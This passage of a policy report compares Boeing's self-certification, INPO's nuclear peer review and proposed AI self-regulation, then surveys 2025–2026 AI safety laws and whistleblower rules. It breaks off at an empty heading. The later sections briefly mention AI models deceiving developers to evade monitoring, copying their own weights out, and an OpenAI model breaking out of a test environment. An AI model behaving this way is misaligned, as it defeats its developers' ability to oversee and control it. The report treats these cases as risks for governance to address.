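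The FAA has since relaxed its controls. It had taken over the final approval of every new 737 MAX airliner in 2019 and of every 787 in 2022. From September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing's representatives did this work in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA returned all of it to Boeing because both groups were making similar findings, as Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. The FAA has also raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 a month to 47. It still has to complete an audit before Boeing can deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly line, according to Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*.

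The weekly turns were a sensible experiment because the FAA could compare what Boeing's representatives did with what its own inspectors did. That is better evidence than a survey of what representatives say about their independence. However, Boeing knew about the comparison, and its representatives may behave differently once it is over. The checks also cover finished aircraft, so they would not reveal a flaw like the one in MCAS, which was part of the approved design. They did not prevent the door plug accident either. The FAA was approving every new 737 MAX itself in October 2023, so it had certified the aircraft with the missing bolts.

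Boeing could also cite the number of reports in Speak Up, but a rise would be as hard to interpret as one in pilots' reports. Employees might only be filing concerns they used to mention to a manager. A more useful figure would be the share of reports that led to a change in a design or work instruction, broken down by site.

### Who can hold up a design

Boeing's written procedures gave employees ways to raise a concern, but not the power to stop work over it. The representatives came closest to having that power because they could refuse an approval. In 2015 and 2016 they identified the weakness that later contributed to both crashes. This is a fair argument for delegation, since an outside inspector might not have known enough to ask about it. But the representatives had no duty to take an unresolved concern to the FAA, and Boeing controlled their careers.

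Giving all the work back to the FAA would not be enough, because an independent regulator can protect an engineer who objects only if its own managers are willing to delay the company. According to the House committee, FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. FAA staff later told the panel that Boeing and FAA managers had made agreements overruling both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's representatives without consulting either.

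A narrower reform would require representatives to tell the FAA about any serious safety concern the company has not resolved, and would stop managers of the programmes they check from deciding their pay. The panel took a step towards the second change by asking Boeing and the FAA to consider removing company managers from the yearly audits of representatives' work. On reporting to the FAA, it recommended that the agency stop pressing representatives for information outside their delegated tasks. That would spare them an awkward position, but without an exception for safety concerns, colleagues could again dismiss a doubt about a system like MCAS without the FAA hearing about it.

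## Peer review in the nuclear industry and its proposed AI counterparts

Boeing's representatives judge the work of the company that pays them. The American nuclear industry also uses engineers from other companies, who take part in peer reviews run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A visiting engineer knows how a plant ought to run, and the managers she criticises have no say over her pay. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies also signed up to a form of self-policing, but it has few of the features that give INPO its influence.

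### Why the utilities founded INPO

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 hurt utilities that had nothing to do with it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a public and regulatory backlash that damaged profits and slowed growth across the American nuclear industry. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict government standards but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". In December 1979, two months after the commission's report, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

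The classic account, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, treats what followed as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the utilities' discovery that each company's future depended on how carefully the others ran their plants. Before that, officials told Rees, the industry had been a set of "independent baronies", according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

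Since 1975, federal law had required every operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant if the damage exceeded the first layer of insurance. But the money was due only after an accident, and this shared risk did not lead the utilities to set up joint inspections until one had happened.

Companies that depend on a common reputation have a reason to fix a bad plant, but also a reason to keep quiet about it. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out. Trout recounts that the two sides abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners.

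### How an INPO review works

The National Commission described INPO's method as it stood around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third of them were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies for that one inspection.

INPO's team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. It watched crews respond to emergencies in a simulator and, where possible, observed the reactor starting up or shutting down. It also examined matters that no single department controls, such as safety culture and how the plant corrected its faults. Writing the report took another week, and reviewing it with INPO's president could take one more. INPO avoided checklists because it thought they would encourage people to tick boxes.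 It shared useful lessons with other plants without naming the site, and inspectors on loan from other companies took what they learned back to their employers.

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, usually in November, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner afterwards, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1, which a former chief nuclear officer compared to winning an Academy Award. About 40% of sites got a 1 and most of the rest got a 2, but 10 to 15%, or seven to ten sites, got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to lead to a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

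One chief executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". The other executives could also help, for example by lending staff to the weak plant.

A bad grade from INPO is embarrassing, and it also means higher insurance premiums. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to the plant itself, decontamination and interruptions to power production. NEIL's staff may look at the grades in INPO's office but cannot take copies. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and would probably put its cover at risk. No utility had tried to leave by the time of the commission's report.

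INPO could pay industry salaries, which helped it hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. Its budget for 2010 was $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor. INPO now also monitors plants between visits. In the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, Place describes a digital platform on which a utility can compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry. If INPO finds a large enough gap, it gives the plant a written "area for improvement".

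It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made American plants. Emergency shutdowns fell significantly after the 1980s, and the National Commission gives INPO part of the credit. But the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Every utility joined INPO, so there are no non-member plants for comparison. The grades are also confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether plants with bad grades later had more trouble.

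The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. Davis-Besse supports the critics, since INPO had been reviewing plants for two decades when workers found the hole in that reactor's lid.

### Peach Bottom and the regulator's power

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported "clear evidence of declining performance" at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. The *peach bottom chronology* by TMIA, a local campaign group, says they called the problems "longstanding". The following year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the agency did not charge the company with a violation. At this stage the industry's own inspectors were taking the plant's problems more seriously than the regulator.

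INPO was not satisfied with the company's response, so it sent more inspectors, held more meetings with the company and wrote more detailed letters about its concerns. INPO could do little more by itself. The plant kept running until March 1987, when the NRC ordered it to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

Philadelphia Electric then wrote a plan for restarting the plant. A panel of industry executives convened by INPO called the plan seriously flawed, and in 1988 several of the company's top managers lost their jobs. The National Commission describes close cooperation between INPO and the NRC, while Trout, citing Rees, says INPO forced out the chief executive and the chief operating officer by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

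In both versions, INPO understood what was wrong with the management, and the NRC could stop the company from earning money until it changed. Twenty-seven months of peer pressure had not persuaded the executives to change, but they were gone within about a year of the shutdown. One case cannot prove that peer pressure always needs a regulator's backing, but other utilities drew a lesson from this one, and INPO had much more influence afterwards.

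The regulator may matter even when it takes no action. Trout cites Gunningham and Rees's argument that a constant threat of stricter regulation is crucial to sustaining self-regulation. A chief executive who hears a rival's grade in November has more reason to act when everyone at the meeting expects the government to step in if they fail.

### WANO and Fukushima

Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, in response to Chernobyl, to do internationally what INPO did in the United States. Nearly every company that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to WANO, and its teams, like INPO's, carry out confidential peer reviews. But WANO has no counterpart to NEIL that insures all its members, and it works across dozens of countries whose regulators vary widely in strength. A company that ignores a WANO review may therefore have a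 weak regulator at home.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out its emergency power, and three reactors melted down. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the site, nearly three times the height the plant could withstand. Managers asked for further study and did not build defences against a tsunami of that size. In 2012 an investigating commission set up by Japan's parliament blamed the disaster on collusion between the company, the regulators and the government.

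The 2011 Fukushima accident was a hard test for WANO because its reviewers had concentrated on how people ran a plant and said little about whether the plant's design could survive an extreme natural hazard. Even if a review team had asked about the sea wall, it would have needed someone with the power to make TEPCO spend the money, and Japan's regulator was unwilling to use such power. After the accident, WANO extended its reviews to emergency preparedness and some aspects of design, and decided to carry them out every four years instead of about every six.

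The Fukushima accident also hurt operators of other nuclear plants. Trout notes that nearly all of Japan's reactors then stood idle for several years, and that the accident strengthened successful anti-nuclear movements in Germany and Switzerland. WANO's members had known since Chernobyl that an accident at one plant could harm them all, but they had not been strict enough with each other to prevent this one.

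### Whether AI developers are hostages of each other

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons from industry bodies, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI, because such initiatives use companies' own expertise and resources and need not burden them excessively. They make five recommendations to industry consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers set up, and two to national regulators. Their view is fairly optimistic, but they chose these two industries because consortia had been key to making them safer, and industries where self-policing failed would give a less encouraging picture.

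The National Commission describes such a case from finance. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged their risks, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

*AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece by Bhardwaj published in October 2026, applies Rees's phrase to AI. Bhardwaj argues that the largest firms increasingly see themselves as hostages of one another, and that the nuclear industry gives them a blueprint for acting before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. He still considers government regulation essential. But two of the dangers he describes differ from the one that produced INPO. If one AI firm pushes ahead recklessly, he writes, others may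 feel compelled to follow, and if one releases a dangerous model without safeguards, others may take it as permission.

In 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies. A badly run plant in Pennsylvania threatened the reputation of a utility in Illinois, but the two utilities did not compete for customers, so the Illinois company lost no business by helping. AI developers also worry about a shared reputation, but they sell to the same customers. Each has a reason to want the others to be careful and another to release its own model first.

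Trout distinguishes two problems. One is free-riding, in which a developer saves money by cutting corners while its competitors bear much of the damage to the industry's reputation. The other is the "unilateralist's curse", which applies even to well-intentioned developers. Suppose ten developers each consider releasing a type of model that is dangerous, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is about 40%. They could lower this risk by sharing what they know before anyone decides.

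Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. He proposes that the government require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one insurer they own jointly, as the utilities own NEIL. The insurer would then inspect them, and the legal requirement would protect their cooperation on safety from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in the idea. He concedes to sceptics that the operators of Three Mile Island already had liability insurance from a commercial insurer when the accident happened.

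### The proposed standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. Developers would give new models to the body up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. These details come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy.

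Hassabis modeled his proposed AI body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The industry funds FINRA, but FINRA answers to the SEC and can fine brokers or bar them from the business, which makes it stricter than INPO. Hassabis also wanted industry to provide most of the AI body's funding, so that it could afford first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large tests. INPO similarly needed to pay industry salaries.

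The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing an AI standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By the end of the month, the planned body was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which adds that the labs had first wanted federal oversight.

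Other AI companies objected to the proposed standards body. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them.

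Gomez has a competitor's motive for raising this worry, but it is reasonable. If the three companies design a test that every model must eventually pass, they could tailor it to their own models or make it too expensive for smaller companies. INPO largely avoided this problem because it includes every American nuclear operator and its members were not competing for each other's customers.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also warn that companies that pay for their own evaluation may get the answer they want, as happened when banks paid agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to prevent this by giving public representatives a majority on its board. The three propose a stricter separation for AI, in which only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the safety standards, while developers would fund shared testing tools.

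They also point out that outside testers currently see a model only if its developer agrees, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. An INPO team, by comparison, spends two weeks inside the plant, and the utility has little practical choice about letting it in. There is also no settled science of testing frontier models. A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies, which was never a serious concern for FINRA.

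### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, at the White House, Trump and six AI executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The executives were Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describe a four-point plan with these main promises:

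- The company will adopt "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- The staff who oversee the models will have enough authority to stop them from hacking or otherwise gaining improper access to computer systems.
- An independent outside auditor will assess whether the controls work.
- A committee of the company's board will evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors.

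Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced any way to enforce it. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote him on why it would work: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". He expected the companies to be "policing each other". This is Rees's argument in brief, but none of the reported steps has one company checking another.

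The accord was a stopgap. Its signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" in law, and Zuckerberg called it a start. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written two weeks later for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves questions unanswered.

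Critics thought the accord's language was vague and that it trusted companies too much. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Within days, the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants to ensure that the labs' decisions serve the public interest. INPO's history supports these critics on enforcement, but it also suggests that outside regulators would do better with the industry's help.

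### The AI plans beside INPO

| | INPO | Standards body, as Hassabis proposed it | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Permanent inspectors and engineers from other utilities | The body's own technical staff | An outside auditor working with each company |
| What they inspect | How people run the plant, including safety culture | New models, shortly before release | The company's internal controls |
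| Who sees the results | The plant's managers and all the utilities' chief executives; the NRC hears of serious problems | Unsettled, partly because some findings could be state secrets | A committee of the company's own board |
| What a bad result costs | Embarrassment before peers, higher premiums and possibly a shutdown | Little at first; later, perhaps, access to the American market | No stated penalty |
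| Which regulator stands behind it | The NRC | Unsettled; FINRA answers to the SEC | None |

Neither AI plan is peer review in INPO's sense, because neither would send an Anthropic engineer to OpenAI for two weeks to watch how a team decides whether a model is ready and bring ideas back to her own company. Trade secrets are the obvious obstacle to such visits. Michael Bromwich, who headed the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, warned that oil companies might be reluctant to reveal confidential technology to one another if their industry copied INPO. The National Commission reported his warning but still thought a safety institute could borrow experts from member companies, provided it protected the companies' confidential information. INPO also borrows inspectors for long periods, which might suit AI better than brief visits by a rival's staff, since an engineer who will work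 for the institute for two years is less likely to take recent secrets back to a competitor.

The Joint Commitment resembles INPO more closely than the standards body does in what it examines. A model can pass a test of its hacking ability even if the company's staff are afraid to report problems with it, but an auditor who studies internal controls might notice that fear. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise proposes that third parties assess developers' safety and security practices. But under the Joint Commitment, a critical report goes to directors of the company it criticises. At INPO's meeting, 25 other chief executives hear about a bad plant, and they expect to suffer if its managers do nothing.

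The signatories could copy that meeting without waiting for Congress by agreeing to read their auditors' main conclusions to one another in private once a year. They would need legal advice on antitrust, and with only six companies taking part, each might be tempted to use a rival's bad result to win customers. The meeting would still give them some of the mutual pressure that Trump said they were already under.

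AI developers cannot supply the regulator themselves. They have some legal duties in California and the European Union, but nothing in the accord gives an agency the power that the NRC used at Peach Bottom. On the day he signed it, Trump promised not to limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails", which weakens the threat that Gunningham and Rees thought self-regulation needs. Hassabis's plan would create such a power in its later stage, when a developer that refused testing could not release its model in the United States. Until then, an AI company that received a warning like the one INPO gave Philadelphia Electric in 1984 could respond as that company did.

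## Safety culture duties and promises of AI developers

The Joint Commitment that six AI executives signed in September 2026 carries no penalty, but their companies have some legal duties. EU rules for the most capable models began to apply in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's follow in January 2027. The state rules mainly cover published documents, incidents and whistleblowers. Only the EU has a text that says developers should look after their culture, and signing it is voluntary.

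### The EU's measure on risk culture

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted under the direction of independent experts, that describes one way to comply. The European Commission (2025) presents the Code's Safety and Security chapter as a set of "concrete state-of-the-art practices" that developers can use to meet the Act's duties on systemic risk.

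The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and find another way to show that it does.

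Measure 8.3 of the chapter covers risk culture, the Code's term for how a developer's leaders and staff treat large-scale risks from their models. Signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to ensure that the people in charge of the risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The measure lists seven "examples of indicators" joined by "and/or", so a company can leave out any one of them without breaking its promise if it takes other appropriate measures.

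Measure 8.1 is much more exact about who is responsible for what. Under it, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, will presume that a company has complied if it meets a short list of conditions. For example, a board committee must oversee systemic risk, and at least one executive who monitors the risk must have no responsibility for research or products. Boeing's representatives lacked that kind of separation from the programmes they checked. A company can prove that it has such an executive, but it has no comparable way to prove that its risk culture is healthy.

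### What the seven indicators ask for

Leaders should set the tone from the top, for example by clearly communicating to staff the company's safety framework, which sets out how it assesses and controls systemic risks. The closest of the NRC's nine traits, that leaders show a commitment to safety in their decisions and behaviour, is much harder to achieve. An AI executive could satisfy the European example with a clear email, whereas NRC assessors sit in on meetings to see what managers emphasise.

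Under this indicator, the company should allow staff to challenge decisions about systemic risk. This is close to INSAG's "questioning attitude", which did not help much at Boeing because nobody took the engineers' questions about MCAS further. INSAG also asks whether staff have a route of appeal. The indicator has no equivalent, so a signatory can decide what happens to an objection after a manager rejects it.

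Under the Code, incentives should discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risks should be independent enough to do so without bias. INSAG gave managers similar advice. The Code sets no amount or test, so even the 4% weight that Boeing gave product safety in executives' bonuses might have complied. To judge an AI developer's incentives and independence, an outsider would need to know what a safety tester gains from a launch, including any rise in the value of her shares, and whether the head of the product contributes to her performance review.

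The indicator on surveys comes closest to checking for a chilled work environment. Anonymous surveys should show that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for raising them, and understand the framework. Unlike an American nuclear plant, a signatory to the Code can decide when to survey its staff and what to ask. It can also report a single average for the whole company. Two of the three findings concern only what staff know, as did the 97% figure that Boeing's chief executive gave Congress.

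Employees should be using internal reporting channels, and the company should act appropriately on what they report. The nuclear counterpart is the employee concerns programme. The company's response is the more useful indicator, because heavy use of a channel is as hard to interpret as a high count of allegations to the NRC. An AI developer could ask people who had used the channel whether they would use it again, as the consultants did at Millstone, and publish the results every year without revealing the concerns themselves.

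The company should also tell workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and make the policy easy to find, for instance on its website. Nuclear licensees similarly have to post a notice of workers' rights. Outsiders can check this indicator more easily than any other, but they learn little from it, since a worker can know the policy and still be afraid to use it.

The last indicator is a ban on retaliation against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe. Section 211 bans such retaliation against American nuclear workers. The Code defines retaliation broadly, including negative evaluations and hostile work environments, which are closer to what Boeing's representatives described than dismissal is. The ban applies to "any person", so it can also cover contractors. But it refers to information for the authorities,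 so it does not clearly protect an engineer who has told only her manager, which is where most concerns ought to be raised first.

### What the AI Office can enforce

The Commission's enforcement powers take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can then request information, gain access to models and have models recalled. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is far more than any American state can impose on an AI developer.

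These powers enforce the duties in the Act, and the indicators are only evidence of how a signatory meets those duties. A developer would not break the law merely by never surveying its staff. But signatories also promise to keep a record of their measures and key decisions on systemic risk, and to show it to the AI Office on request. Officials could use that promise to request the survey questions, the response rate in each team, and a list of what managers changed afterwards. They would have good reason to ask for more if a developer sent only a company-wide average.

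The arrangement resembles the NRC's policy statement, but it isn't backed by a licence or resident inspectors. The experts who drafted the Code thought the AI Office had excellent staff but too few of them, and urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Even with that many, its officials would be in Brussels, relying on documents to judge work done mostly in California.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive also protects employees in Europe who report certain breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends this protection to those who report breaches of the Act. The Code's drafters considered the existing protections too limited and asked for a dedicated channel for contacting the AI Office anonymously. The Office opened one in November 2025.

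### Whom California protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that built an equally capable model with less computing would not be covered, so a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

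Such a company may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve one of a few kinds of event, such as a model evading its developer's control. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate, but SB 53 does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

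Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests whether a model could help build a weapon clearly qualifies. An engineer who trains the model and notices that it is evading its monitoring may not, and a contractor who notices the same thing almost certainly does not. The federal law and the NRC's nuclear power regulation both protect workers in any job, including contractors' employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments to the bill for narrowing eligibility.

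California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer, like any employee, if she reported a suspected breach of the law, including a breach of SB 53. But she would have no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. This is a serious gap in a young industry with few rules, because engineers will often see a danger before legislators think to ban it.

A covered employee who suffers retaliation is in a fairly strong position. She has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even if she had not made the report. The same test applies to nuclear workers who complain under Section 211. If the covered employee wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

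She may also ask a judge for a temporary order, for example to keep her job while the case continues. The judge must consider the "chilling effect on other covered employees" when deciding. None of the other AI laws described here mentions such an effect. In California, a judge considers it only after somebody has suffered retaliation and gone to court, whereas the NRC acted at Watts Bar without waiting for a lawsuit.

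The largest developers must also run an internal channel where covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report. At Boeing, a rule like this might have brought the doubts about MCAS to the company's leaders. But the company still investigates itself, and nobody outside checks whether staff trust the channel.

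In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring employers to remind staff of their rights. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports that covered employees send to the state. If the summary combines all the companies, readers will not be able to see a jump in reports from one company, like the jump at the St. Lucie nuclear plant in 2024.

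### Which incidents developers must report

| Rules | First report due | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for breaching the AI Act |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
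| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The new state deadlines match the 72 hours in the EU's aviation rules. The larger difference lies in what counts as reportable. An aviation occurrence need not have harmed anyone, whereas the three American states define a "critical safety incident" in four ways, and three of them require actual harm:

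- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

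The item on deception is a true near-miss rule, and a good one, because a model that has learned to hide things from its developer could do much worse later. But if thieves copied a model's weights and had not yet hurt anyone with them, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft, just as a similar rule would not have required the United crew of 1974 to report their near miss.

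The EU Code covers more, because a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is injured, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. The Code also defines near misses, but signatories mention them only when describing patterns connected with a serious incident they are already reporting, so a developer with many near misses and no serious incident would have nothing to report.

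The American states partly make up for this by requiring summaries of risk assessments. California requires the largest developers to summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally and to send the summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A frank assessment would discuss near misses, but the developer decides what to assess and how to summarise it.

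The fines are small for companies of this size. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer large enough to be subject to the fine, and less than half of what the NRC fined Millstone's operator. None of the three states can order a developer to stop using a model until its staff feel free to speak, which is the stronger kind of pressure that worked at Millstone.

### New York and Illinois

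New York legislators replaced the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) with a version close to California's law before it took effect. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the largest developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027, and that the attorney general, Letitia James, announced in November 2026 a unit to enforce the law. The bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) has sections on transparency, incident reports and violations but none on protecting employees. This omission matters less than it would elsewhere because New York's general whistleblower law, unlike most states', also protects employees who report dangers that break no law.

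Illinois went further than either state on outside checks. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor examines whether the company has followed its own framework and the law's other transparency requirements. The auditor's report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real power. The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

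This is the closest any AI law comes to requiring an outside culture assessment, and a determined auditor could learn a lot about culture from the part on internal controls. But the law entitles the auditor only to "materials" and does not mention staff interviews, which were central to the assessment at Millstone. An Illinois developer picks its own auditor, and no regulator can veto the choice as the NRC could at Millstone. The developer can hire the same firm every year, although it may not make payment depend on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes access to staff interviews and governance records, cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and regular in-depth assessments of safety culture. The lowest level of assurance it proposes matches the best current practice in AI.

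Illinois copied much of the whistleblower section of California's SB 53. SB 53 already contains the anonymous channel with monthly updates, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as an improvement on California. Illinois's remedies are weaker. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that a covered employee in California can sue over retaliation, whereas the Illinois act creates no right to sue. Nor does the act list retaliation among the violations that can lead to a fine. An employee in Illinois would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act.

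Under Illinois's registration rule, the largest developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and whom to contact, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The requirement is a little like a licence, but the state does not assess whether the company is fit to run the model, whereas the NRC assesses a company's fitness before it licenses a reactor.

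### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the amendment as the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The amendment was not yet law when the paper was written in August 2026.

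The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. The danger need not be catastrophic, and protection is not limited to staff who work on risk. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real, and they could report it inside or outside the company. No contract could force them to take a dispute to private arbitration. The version in the defence bill also covers contractors. The bill would give AI workers protections close to those nuclear workers have under Section 211.

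Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Hugging Face breach, which happened when an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment. Federal law protects government employees who report such dangers, but most private-sector protections apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing. It is therefore unclear whether the law would have protected a private-sector employee who foresaw the breach and warned a government body.

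They also describe OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But a product that harms children one at a time could easily be a substantial and specific danger, even though it is unlikely to meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which requires a single large incident.

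Congress could also weaken existing protections by overriding SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. If such a law passed without strong protections of its own, AI employees in California could lose their right to sue under SB 53.

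### What the companies have promised

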